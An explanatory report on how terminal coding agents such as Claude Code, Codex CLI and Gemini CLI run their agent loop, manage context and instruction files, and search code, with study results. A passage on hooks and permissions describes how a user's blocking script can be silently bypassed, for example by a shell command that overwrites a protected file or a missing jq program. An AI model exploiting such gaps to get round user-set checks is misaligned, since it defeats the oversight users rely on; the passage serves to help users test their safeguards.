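# Command-line coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI: how they manage context and what users must still supervise

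## What a command-line coding agent is and how a session runs

A command-line coding agent is a program that lets a language model work on a software project through a terminal, the text window where a user types commands. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project's files, edits them and runs commands until it has a result to report. The best-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google (CLI stands for command-line interface).

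Earlier coding assistants mostly worked inside an editor and suggested a few lines at a time for the programmer to accept or reject. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) credits Claude Code with leading the move to the terminal. Programmers already manage versions, build software and log in to remote servers from there, so an agent in the terminal can use the same tools they do. When Google launched Gemini CLI in June 2025, the developer Simon Willison said he was somewhat surprised by how widely such tools had spread, because he had heard from many people who were spending hundreds of dollars a month on Claude Code.

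### The project the agent works on

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which is a folder of files and a record of every saved change. Most use a program called Git to keep that record. The project usually also has a test suite, a set of small programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with what the programmer expected. Running the suite produces a list of passes and failures. A pass means only that the code behaves as expected in the cases the programmers thought to test.

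A diff is a line-by-line record of what a change adds and removes. If a programmer lengthens a login period from 30 minutes to 60, the diff marks the old line with a minus sign and the new line with a plus. On a shared project, the programmer usually submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before anyone merges it. Agents' work takes the same forms, so inspecting it mostly means reading diffs.

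### The model and the harness

A language model can only take in and produce text, so the program around it, called the harness, opens files and starts programs for it. The harness sends the model the maker's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the user's request. The model replies with ordinary text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a request for the harness to do something, such as search the files or run a command. If its rules allow the call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the conversation, and sends everything back to the model.

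OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) calls this cycle the "agent loop", while Google's *Gemini CLI* (2025) calls it a reason-and-act loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides it into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model chooses the order. A question about the code may need only some reading, whereas a bug fix usually repeats all three phases several times.

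### One session, step by step

Anthropic illustrates the loop for developers with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of login code. With a search and a failed first attempt added to Anthropic's example, the session runs like this:

1. The user types the request. The harness sends it to the model along with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any instruction file, a text file of standing guidance for the agent.
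2. The model asks to run the test suite. The harness runs it and returns the output, which lists three failures and mentions a function that decides whether a login has expired.
3. The model asks for a search on that function's name. The harness returns the files and lines where the name occurs.
4. The model asks to read auth.ts and the matching test file, and the harness adds the text of both to the conversation.
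5. The model requests an edit, giving the lines to replace and the new text, and then another test run. The harness changes the file on disk and runs the tests. Two now pass and one still fails.
6. The new error message contains information that the model did not have when it produced the first edit. It requests a second edit and a third test run, and all three tests pass.
7. The model replies with a short report and no tool call. The harness treats the missing tool call as the end of the work and shows the report to the user.

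The harness called the model six times in this session. Anthropic counts each call as a "turn". According to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026), a turn in Codex CLI runs from the user's prompt to the final answer and may contain dozens of model calls. The difference matters when setting a turn limit. Anthropic's own version of the example takes four turns, and a cap of two would stop it before the edit.

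### What the model has to go on

The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Beyond the general knowledge it acquired in training, it can use only what is in its context window, which holds all the text it can take into account at once. Engineers measure the window in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Unblocked's *Claude Code Context Window* (2026), a vendor's guide that draws on Anthropic's documentation, lists a window of 1 million tokens for the model Fable 5.1 and 200,000 for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

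Before step 4 of the session, the model had no information about what auth.ts contained. If a third file depends on the same login rule under a different name and no search finds it, the model will edit without taking that file into account. The copy of a file in the window can also go out of date, because it stays as it was when the harness fetched it, even if the file later changes on disk. When such a change happens, Claude Code adds a note to the conversation.

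Every step makes the conversation longer. The system prompt, tool descriptions, requests and results all stay in the window, and a large file or a command with long output can add thousands of tokens. The starting load is small by comparison. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session, the system prompt takes up about 4,200 of the 200,000 tokens. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces most of the history with a summary, which is called compaction.

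Over a session, the model usually processes far more text than is in the window at any one time, because the harness sends the whole conversation again with every call. If the first call carries 6,000 tokens and each later call adds 2,000, the tenth call carries 24,000 tokens, but the ten calls together total 150,000. In a long session, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Providers reduce the cost by caching the opening part of the text, which stays the same from call to call.

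### The main products and the end of Gemini CLI for individuals

OpenAI released Codex CLI in April 2025, and Google released Gemini CLI that June. Both companies publish the source code, so outsiders can see how the harness assembles context and enforces permissions, and can build their own versions. Alibaba's Qwen Code, for example, began as a copy of Gemini CLI. Anthropic does not publish the source code of Claude Code.

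Google has since withdrawn Gemini CLI from individual account holders, after announcing on 19 May 2026 that it was moving them to a new tool, Antigravity CLI. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Gemini CLI stopped serving the free individual tier and subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra on 18 June 2026, and users can no longer log in to it with a Google account. Businesses with Gemini Code Assist Standard or Enterprise licences keep their access. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI Into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands*, which quotes the May announcement, reports that holders of paid API keys (credentials for pay-per-use access to a model) also keep theirs.

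Google said it did this because its users now want several agents working together. Antigravity CLI shares a harness with Google's desktop application, Antigravity 2.0, so an improvement to one reaches the other. Google warned that the new tool would at first lack some of the old one's features.

Google still maintains Gemini CLI. Its *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) show frequent releases through the summer, many with security fixes, and its *Latest stable release* (2026) lists version 0.64.0, dated 13 October. On the same page, Google warns that it has not optimised the tool for its newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, and directs people who want that model to Antigravity. Brethof AI, a small review site, tried version 0.64.0 for its *Gemini CLI review* and found that a free API key still worked, although a single task used up the day's allowance for one model. The review describes Antigravity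 CLI as closed source. Research from before the change therefore still describes a tool that businesses use, but it is a less certain guide to what individuals now get from Google.

### Why the harness matters as well as the model

Bui's account of OpenDev, an open-source agent, illustrates how much of an agent's behaviour comes from ordinary program code. Bui distinguishes the "scaffolding", which assembles the system prompt and tool descriptions before the first request, from the "harness", which runs the session. Many writers use "harness" for both.

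On each pass, OpenDev reads any new message from the user and condenses older material if the context window is filling. It can then ask a model to reason without tools, since in Bui's view models act too early when tools are available. Next, it asks for an action. Up to five read-only tools can run at once, while tools that change something run one at a time. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, signals that it has finished, or uses up its allowance of error recoveries, or when the number of passes reaches a fixed limit.

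OpenDev's safety design has five layers. One is instructions in the system prompt. The harness implements the other four by withholding certain tools from certain agents, asking the user to approve calls, rejecting commands that match a list of dangerous patterns, and running checking scripts that the user supplies. Instructions are the weakest layer because a model can fail to follow them, whereas it cannot use a tool that the harness never offers.

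In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (July 2026), Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues tested whether a more elaborate harness makes a better agent by keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, from version 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, with the same copy of an open model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server. The tasks were 50 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from Python projects. Twenty were easy, 25 medium and five hard, based on how long a human engineer would need. Each release attempted every task twice, with a ten-minute limit per attempt, for 3,500 runs in all.

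The resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's change passed every required test, averaged 30.5%. It ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no statistically significant trend (a rank correlation of 0.21 with release order, p = 0.23). One of the earliest releases, version 0.0.14, reached 39%. Token use per task rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. These totals cover all the calls in a task, so they can exceed the size of any one context window. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say the likely causes are an opening block of text that grew by about 8% and an 18% increase in calls to the model, each of which resends the whole conversation.

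The two attempts at a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, which implies a random error of about 2.5 percentage points in each release's score. A gap of a few points between neighbouring releases therefore means little, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the full spread from 23% to 39%. With only 35 releases, the study could have missed a modest improvement. The ten-minute limit may have lowered the scores of later releases, since they make more calls. The results come from one harness and one model, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Ben Sghaier and colleagues caution that a stronger model might handle a longer prompt better.

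The study is better evidence that changing the harness affects what an agent costs, and probably how well it works, than that work on harnesses is wasted. The practical difficulty for users is that harnesses change so often. In the period Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined, which ended in February 2026, Gemini CLI averaged 10.3 releases a week and Codex CLI 12.4. Most such tools either update themselves or prompt the user to update. Someone whose agent gets worse overnight may therefore be running the same model in a different harness. Benchmark scores are also more informative when reported with the harness version as well as the model name.

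### Two things to supervise

A user has to watch what the agent does to the machine and judge whether its code is correct. These tasks require different kinds of attention.

Claude Code can run any command the user could run from the same terminal, including package installers and scripts. It saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can reverse the edits, but these copies cannot undo changes to a remote database or live service. The harness can enforce limits on what Claude Code does because every tool call passes through it. Its permission mode determines which calls run without asking the user. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, in which a second model checks risky actions instead of the user.

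An agent can stay within every permission and still deliver a faulty fix. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the work in an ordinary session stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more information, and the user then has to check the result. The model's judgement can be wrong. In the Qwen Code experiments, the agent produced a change in 52% to 94% of tasks, depending on the release, and a correct one in only 23% to 39%. The benchmark's tests exposed the faulty changes, but in a project without such tests, someone would have had to find them by reading the diffs.

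## Writing standing instructions for the agent

An instruction file lets a user give standing instructions once, such as how they prefer to run the tests, instead of repeating them in every session. The file is usually in Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists), and the harness adds its contents to the conversation before the user's first request. Claude Code looks for files named CLAUDE.md, Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md and Codex CLI for AGENTS.md. Many other agents also read AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories that contain an AGENTS.md file.

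Anthropic suggests adding a line to the instruction file when the model makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user types a correction that they also typed last session. In practice, developers include much more than corrections. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2025) classifies 328 instruction files from 100 popular projects that used Claude Code by their section headings. Sections on software architecture appeared in 72.6% of the files, general development guidelines in 44.8%, a project overview in 39%, testing guidance in 35.4% and commands in 33.2%. The median file had seven sections, and one had 213.

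### Where each tool looks

All three tools combine several files. A user-wide file in the home folder applies to every project on the machine. A project file sits in the repository, so the whole team shares it. Further files in subfolders can cover one part of the code. The harness joins the files it finds into one text, with the broadest guidance first. The table draws on Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*. In the table, `~` means the home folder, and the working folder is where the user starts the agent.

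| | Claude Code (November 2026) | Codex CLI (May 2026) | Gemini CLI (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-wide file | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` | `~/.gemini/GEMINI.md` |
| Files that load at the start | Those in the working folder and every folder above it | One per folder, from the project's top folder down to the working folder | Those in the workspace folders and their parent folders |
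| Files in folders further down | Load when the agent reads or edits a file there | Do not load | Load when a tool opens a file there |

The last row matters most in large projects. Suppose the payments team keeps its own instruction file in `shop/payments`, and a user starts the agent in `shop` and asks for a change to `shop/payments/refund.py`. Claude Code and Gemini CLI load the team's file when the agent opens `refund.py`. Codex CLI stops searching at the working folder, so the user has to start it inside `shop/payments` for it to load that file.

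Codex CLI also stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, a default that the user can raise. It works from the top folder down, so it leaves out the files closest to the work. Claude Code loads each file in full at launch but skips any file over 4 MiB. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because longer files take up more of the context window and the model follows them less reliably.

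Instruction files may contradict one another. OpenAI says later files override earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt, but the model still receives both. Anthropic warns that the model may follow either of two conflicting instructions. Codex CLI lets users replace a file entirely by adding an AGENTS.override.md, which makes the harness ignore the AGENTS.md in the same folder.

### Sharing one file between tools

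A team whose members use different agents will want a single instruction file. Claude Code has read AGENTS.md directly since version 2.1.277, but by default only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. A CLAUDE.local.md, which holds one developer's private notes on a project, has the same effect as a CLAUDE.md. A developer who adds one therefore loses the team's instructions in AGENTS.md, unless they change a setting or import that file.

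An import is a line in a CLAUDE.md, such as `@AGENTS.md`, that the harness replaces with the contents of the named file. Imported files can import others, up to four steps deep. They load with the file that names them, so splitting a long file this way makes it tidier but doesn't save space in the context window. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's files import something from outside the working folder, because someone else may have written the import.

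Gemini CLI uses the same `@` notation and can be set to look for AGENTS.md as well as GEMINI.md. Its successor reads AGENTS.md and still accepts GEMINI.md, according to *Antigravity CLI*, a guide for users of Flutter, Google's app-building toolkit.

### Rules that load only when needed

Claude Code can also load instructions only when they become relevant. A user adds a file to the project's `.claude/rules/` folder that starts with a list of the paths it applies to. A rule for `src/api/**/*.ts`, for example, loads only when the agent reads or edits a TypeScript file under `src/api`, so it takes up no space in the context window before then.

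Since version 2.1.309, these rules and the files in subfolders have had a separate size limit. In a session with a 200,000-token window, the model receives the first 40,000 characters and a note to read the rest. Compaction also removes these files from the context. The harness reloads the main project file immediately, but these files return only when the agent next works with a matching file.

### Notes the agent keeps for itself

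Claude Code also has a store called auto memory, which is on by default for sessions on the user's own machine. As the model works, it saves notes on the user's preferences and corrections, project decisions that the code does not record, and where to find outside information. Each repository has its own folder of notes, with an index file named MEMORY.md. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of that index, whichever comes first, at the start of each session, and the model opens individual notes when it needs them. The folder stays on one machine, so colleagues do not see it.

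When a user asks Gemini CLI to remember something, the agent stores it with a tool named save_memory. Google's *Manage context and memory* gives the network address of a test server as one example. But the tool writes to the user's global memory file, so an address that belongs to one project will also be in the context of every other project. Project-specific facts are better placed in the project's own GEMINI.md.

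### Checking what loaded

When an agent ignores an instruction, the first thing to check is whether the model received it. In Claude Code, `/context all` lists the files that loaded at launch under "Memory files". The `/memory` command, which opens instruction files and saved notes for editing, is a weaker check because it also lists standard locations for CLAUDE.md files that don't exist yet. Instruction files in subfolders appear in neither list at first, but the terminal shows a file's path when it loads.

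Gemini CLI's `/memory show` prints the whole combined text. This is the most direct check that any of the three tools offers. If the user edits a GEMINI.md during a session, `/memory reload` applies the change. For Codex CLI, OpenAI suggests asking the agent to summarise its current instructions or looking in the session log. The log is better evidence because the agent's summary may leave something out.

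### Do the files improve the agent's work?

Gloaguen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, published the first large test in February 2026. Existing benchmarks draw on projects without instruction files, so the team built a new one from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such files. Its 138 tasks include bug fixes and new features. The team also used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from 11 popular Python projects.

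Four pairs of agent and model attempted each task once with no instruction file, once with a file the agent generated through its own setup command, and, on the new benchmark, once with the developers' file. They resolved the following percentages of the 138 tasks.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
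| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the average by 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21) and the generated files lowered it by about 2 (p = 0.37). Neither difference is statistically significant. A p-value of 0.21 means that if the files had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear 21% of the time. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about 4 points (p = 0.038). On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered the average by half a point (p = 0.87), which is also not significant.

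The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new benchmark, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. All three increases are statistically significant. For Claude Code, the cost of a task on the new benchmark rose from $1.15 without a file to $1.33 with a generated one.

Each score in the table has a standard error of about 4 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 2 or 3 points from the developers' files. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite the task descriptions into precise specifications, which may have left less for an instruction file to add. The tests check only whether the code works, so a file that got the agent to follow the team's naming rules would not have raised the score for doing so.

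Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment that July with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python repositories. The agent had no instruction file in one condition, the whole file in its prompt in another, and a set of topic pages to consult in the third. For two of the repositories, the topic pages held far more text than the instruction file. Three attempts per task in each condition gave 288 scored runs.

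Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no file and 55.6% in each of the other conditions. Codex CLI passed 58.8% with no file, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the topic pages. None of these differences is statistically significant, but with so few tasks, that is weak evidence that the instructions have no effect. Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

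Khatri also examined runs that failed only a few tests. In one, the agent was supposed to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. In another, the agent built a whole compiler optimisation but introduced a bug in it. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, not project knowledge that an instruction file could have supplied. Khatri then reran two of these near misses under all conditions, and the instruction file never turned a failure into a pass. This explanation for the flat scores is plausible but not demonstrated, because it rests on one researcher's judgement of four tasks.

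### Why studies disagree about cost

Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*. According to Khatri's summary, Codex-family agents finished sooner and produced fewer output tokens when an AGENTS.md was present. That is hard to reconcile with a 20% cost increase, even though total cost also includes input tokens.

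Khatri suggests that the two teams' tasks may have differed in difficulty for the agents they used, citing the finding that six of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for one agent but not the other. The suggestion rests partly on a misreading, because Khatri says the ETH Zurich study tested only Claude agents, when it also tested Codex with two models.

The average effect of instruction files on cost in a study may depend on what those files contain. Gloaguen and colleagues removed one type of section at a time from the generated files and reran the tasks with GPT-5.2. Without the section on testing, the average cost fell by 21% on the new benchmark and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in the resolve rate. An agent that reads advice to test thoroughly runs more tests, and each run costs money. A line that saves the agent work could reduce the cost instead.

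### What the files are good for

The agents in the ETH Zurich study followed their instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a program for installing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Some of that gap must come from projects that have no use for the tool, but the agents also used such tools more on the same tasks with a file than without one.

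Overviews of the code did not help, though they are among the most common contents of instruction files and the setup commands of Codex and Qwen Code explicitly ask for one. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before first opening a file that the original developers had changed, and an instruction file did not meaningfully reduce that number for any of the agents. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps because it searched for the instruction file and reread it when the text was already in its context.

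The likely reason is that agents can find the same information elsewhere. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories, the generated files improved results by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. They left Claude Code out of this test because of the expense. An overview may therefore be useful in a project with no documentation. In any other project, the useful lines tell the agent something it would not learn from the code, such as which command to use or which of two conventions is current.

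### Cutting a file down

Khatri's experiment has a good example of a useful line. One of the three repositories, a compiler called opshin, has an AGENTS.md that warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times when it had to look up the same text itself. Average working time fell from about 45 minutes to 34.

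The resolve rate did not improve, and the evidence is weak. It comes from only five tasks, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.125), and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards. Codex CLI showed no such saving. The saving is easy to explain, though, because a test command doesn't show how long the tests will take, so an agent without the warning finds out by waiting.

Suppose a Python booking service has a 180-line CLAUDE.md. The file opens with a description of the service, a 60-line list of folders and a 30-line list of dependencies. All of this can be cut because the agent can get it from the README or a quick search. A request for "clean, readable code" can also be cut because it is too vague to check, as can a set of spacing rules that the project's formatter already applies.

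A 35-line release procedure matters a few times a year. It belongs in what Claude Code calls a skill, a separate set of instructions that loads only when the user invokes it or the model judges it relevant. Twenty lines about the web interface can become a rule that loads with the files in that folder. The file also has the line "Run all tests after every change", which in a project with a slow test suite is worse than no instruction at all. After rewriting that line, the user has this:

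```
- Install packages with `uv`, not `pip`.
- The full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. While working, run
  only the tests for the module you changed, for example
  `pytest tests/test_refunds.py`. Run the full suite once, at the end.
- Store prices as whole pence. Some older modules still use pounds.
- Do not edit existing files in `migrations/`. Add a new one instead.
```

Each line is specific enough to check against the diff or the list of commands. The line about prices is there because the code contains both conventions, and a search might return the wrong one first.

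Anthropic now builds similar advice into Claude Code. Its `/doctor` command proposes cutting folder layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews from a project's CLAUDE.md and keeping pitfalls, reasons and unusual conventions. From version 2.1.283, `/doctor prompt-audit` also checks for instructions that contradict each other or refer to files that no longer exist.

### Requests and enforced rules

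The harness does not enforce the line about migrations. Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a message in the conversation, after the system prompt, and the text only makes some outputs more likely than others. If the model requests an edit to an old migration, the harness does not check the request against the instruction file. Anthropic says it does not guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or conflict.

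A hook is a way to have the harness act instead. It is usually a small script that the user writes and registers in a settings file, and the harness runs it at a fixed point in the session, whatever the model has produced. A hook can make sure that something always happens: one of Anthropic's examples runs a formatting program after every edit. It can also block a tool call. To enforce the rule about slow tests, a hook would work like this:

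1. The model requests the command `pytest`, with no test file named.
2. Before running it, the harness starts the user's script and passes it the name of the tool and the full command.
3. The script finds no test file in the command. It writes the message "Name the test file for the module you changed" and ends with exit code 2, a number that tells the harness to block the call.
4. The harness cancels the command and sends the message to the model, which can then request a narrower test run.

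The script applies its rule mechanically, so it would also block the single full run at the end that the instruction file specifies, unless its author adds an exception. A hook therefore suits a rule that a few lines of code can state exactly, while a preference that depends on circumstances is better left in the instruction file.

Hooks can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. An exit code of 0 means that the script does not block the action, and any code other than 0 or 2 produces an error notice while the action goes ahead, so a script that crashes will usually block nothing. Anthropic's sample script for blocking edits to password settings and similar material uses a separate program, jq, to read the tool call. On a machine without jq, the script would find no file name to check and let every edit through. The sample also runs only when the agent uses its editing tools, so a shell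 command that overwrites the same file would not trigger it. A user who writes a hook should test it with a call that it is supposed to block.

Codex CLI also has hooks, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* includes one that checks shell commands before they run. For an absolute ban in Claude Code, Anthropic recommends permission rules over hooks, because the filter that decides which shell commands trigger a hook is only best-effort.

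## How the agent finds and reads the files it needs

An instruction file covers how to work on a project in general, but each request involves its own set of files. The agent usually has to find them, because a large repository will not fit in the context window. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI search the current files on disk, while some other tools build an index of the project first.

### From a bug report to the right files

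Suppose a booking service has 900 files, and a user gives the agent the report "Some customers get two reminder emails." The search might go like this:

1. The model asks for file names that contain "remind". The harness returns `jobs/send_reminders.py` and its test file.
2. The model reads the job, which passes each of tomorrow's bookings to the function `notify` in `core/messaging.py`. Nothing in the job would send an email twice.
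3. `core/messaging.py` has 3,000 lines, so the model searches it for `def notify`, finds the function at line 2,310 and reads 60 lines from there. The function does not check for earlier emails.
4. The model searches the whole project for `notify(`. The results include a file it has not seen, `jobs/nudge.py`.
5. The model reads `jobs/nudge.py`, an older job that emails the same customers.
6. A search for "nudge" leads to `config/schedule.yml`, which starts both jobs every night.

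The agent has opened four files and read only part of one. Step 4 matters most because `jobs/nudge.py` never uses the word "reminder", so a search for that word would not find it. An agent that stopped after step 3 might have added a check to `send_reminders.py` and left the second email in place.

Step 1 matches file names against a pattern such as `**/*remind*`, where the asterisks stand for any text. The later searches look inside files for either a fixed keyword or a regular expression, a pattern that can match several possibilities. For example, `notify|remind` finds lines with either word. Programmers often call this kind of search "grep", after a Unix program. The Claude Code names in the table come from a University of Virginia course page.

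| Job | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI (2025 releases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files | Glob, LS | Shell commands such as `rg --files` | glob, list_directory |
| Search text | Grep | Shell commands such as `rg` | search_file_content |
| Read a file | Read | Shell commands such as `sed` | read_file |

The Read tool returns about 2,000 lines by default, but the model can read a different part of the file. In the example, reading `core/messaging.py` from the top would have stopped 310 lines before `notify`. Partial reads save tokens but leave the rest of the file out of the context, including any setting near the top that changes how the function behaves.

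*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) compares Codex CLI with OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, and Ark, a 1,471-line research agent that Valente wrote to show how such programs work. Its information on Codex CLI and OpenCode comes from an earlier classification by Benjamin Rombaut. Codex CLI gives the model more than 20 tools, OpenCode more than 18, and Ark five. Codex CLI and OpenCode can search code by keyword or regular expression, while Ark can search only by keyword.

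Ark still solved eight of ten small maintenance tasks with the model gpt-5.4-mini. In six of the ten runs, it listed the files, read some and produced a patch. These results are weak evidence about searching large projects because the test application had only eight main files.

### Searching by meaning

Text search requires a query that matches words in the code. An embedding index is designed for cases where the request and the code use different words. An indexing program cuts each file into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search tool turns the query into a vector in the same way and returns the chunks with the most similar vectors. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, **a·b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are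 at right angles.

Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, uses such an index alongside a fast text search. A copy of Cursor's documentation published in June by Tech Dev Notes (2026) gives the example of a question about where a project handles authentication. The index can find `middleware/session.ts` even though the file never contains the word "authentication". In the booking service, a query about duplicate reminders might similarly find `jobs/nudge.py` on the first try.

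### Why Anthropic and Cursor chose differently

Anthropic's main objection to an index is that it goes out of date. *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (Anthropic, 2026) describes indexes that lag behind a busy team by hours, days or weeks, so that a search returns, without warning, a function the team has since renamed. Claude Code reads the live files, so the user has no index to build, maintain or upload to a server. Anthropic acknowledges that this works best when the model has enough context to know where to look. Searching for a vague pattern across a billion lines would fill the context window before the work began.

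Cursor tries to keep its index from going stale by using a Merkle tree, according to Plushcap's *January 2026 Summaries* (2026). Each file has a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and each folder has one computed from the fingerprints inside it. If a folder's fingerprint has not changed, Cursor can skip everything in it, so it reprocesses only the files that changed. A new team member can also start from a colleague's index, and Cursor uses fingerprints to check that they get results only from code they are allowed to see.

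Cursor bases its case for the index on its own measurements. In November 2025, it reported that its agent answered questions about code 12.5% more accurately with both text search and semantic search (search by embeddings) than with text search alone. According to ZenML's *Enhancing AI coding agent performance with custom semantic search* (2025), Cursor trained the embedding model on records of agent sessions.

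The effect on everyday work was much smaller. Cursor also ran a live experiment with its users, in which semantic search raised code retention, the share of the agent's code that users kept, by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in projects of at least 1,000 files. Users sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up messages when semantic search was off. AI Engineer, a conference site, points out that these averages include many requests for which semantic search was little help, so the gains may have been larger on the requests that needed it.

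The two companies' products have since become more alike. In a July 2026 forum thread, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a user noticed that Cursor's agent was running only text searches and file reads. According to the reply, the agent now mainly works that way, especially with newer models such as Composer 2.5, although the index still helps with retrieval. The reply also said that text search is often faster and more accurate for a project of about 250 files, like the user's.

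### Controlled comparisons of text and embedding search

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (*Embeddings vs. Grep*, 2026) set out to explain why embeddings do so well on benchmarks even though coding agents manage with text search. Their main test uses 1,265 descriptions of real changes to ten Python projects. For each description, a search method ranks the project's files, and the right answers are the source files the original developers edited.

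The text search in this test is BM25, a standard formula that ranks a file higher when it contains more of the query's words, with extra weight for words that are rare in the project. The test's score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right files appear nearer the top of the first ten results. If there is only one right file, ranking it first scores 1, second 0.63 and eighth 0.32.

When BM25 searched the same 1,000-character chunks as the embedding model, the embedding model scored 0.12 to 0.19 higher. Chunks suit embedding models, which cut off long inputs, but BM25 does better with whole files, and using them narrowed the gap. In a third version, a language model read the description and added likely function names, file names and error terms to the query before BM25 ran.

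| Source of the descriptions | Embeddings | BM25, whole files | BM25 with added names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench issue reports | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Pull requests, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Pull requests, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Pull requests, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

With the added names, BM25 did at least as well as embeddings in every test, although its lead was statistically significant only for the SWE-bench reports. The same additions helped the embedding model much less. The training data of the model that wrote the names may have included these public projects, but the method also did better on changes that developers proposed after the model's release.

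For one change to the Python library pandas, the wording of the description affected whether BM25 or the embedding model ranked the right file higher. The original title contained "DOC" and "docs", which pulled BM25 towards documentation files, so BM25 ranked the right file eighth, while the embedding model ranked it first. With a rewritten description that stated the fault in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the file first and the embedding model ranked it seventh.

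Combining the two rankings worked better than using either alone. On a separate set of 539 descriptions from 91 projects, the combination scored 0.551, embeddings 0.533 and BM25 0.432. Xue and colleagues tried many ways to predict from a query which method would do better, and none worked reliably.

These tests cover a single search, but an agent can read the results and search again. Xue and colleagues gave an agent 96 tasks and measured how often it edited exactly the same files as the original developers. That share varied by only about 4 percentage points between text search, an embedding index and other options. On 30 of the tasks, the share ranged from 3% to 30% across four setups with three different models. This suggests that a good model makes up for much of the weakness of text search by searching for names that the code is likely to contain.

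Other studies are more favourable to embeddings. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (August 2026), semantic search was more accurate than an agent that explored the files, for all four models tested. It also used fewer input tokens and cost less per correct answer. The advantage was modest for two Gemini 2.5 models and large for Gemini 3 Flash. The test used questions about Python projects. Cursor's 12.5% result also came from answering questions, so neither study shows that an agent with an index writes better code changes.

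*Small Agents with Semantic Search* (October 2026) trained small models to find the files relevant to a task, some with text search and some with colgrep, a semantic search tool. The colgrep versions chose files more accurately on both benchmarks and at every stage of training, and needed fewer searches. Small models are probably worse at guessing the words a project uses, so they have more to gain from a tool that does not require exact wording.

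Semantic search may help a full commercial agent only slightly. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that adding it cut the time per task by 2%, with no change in quality.

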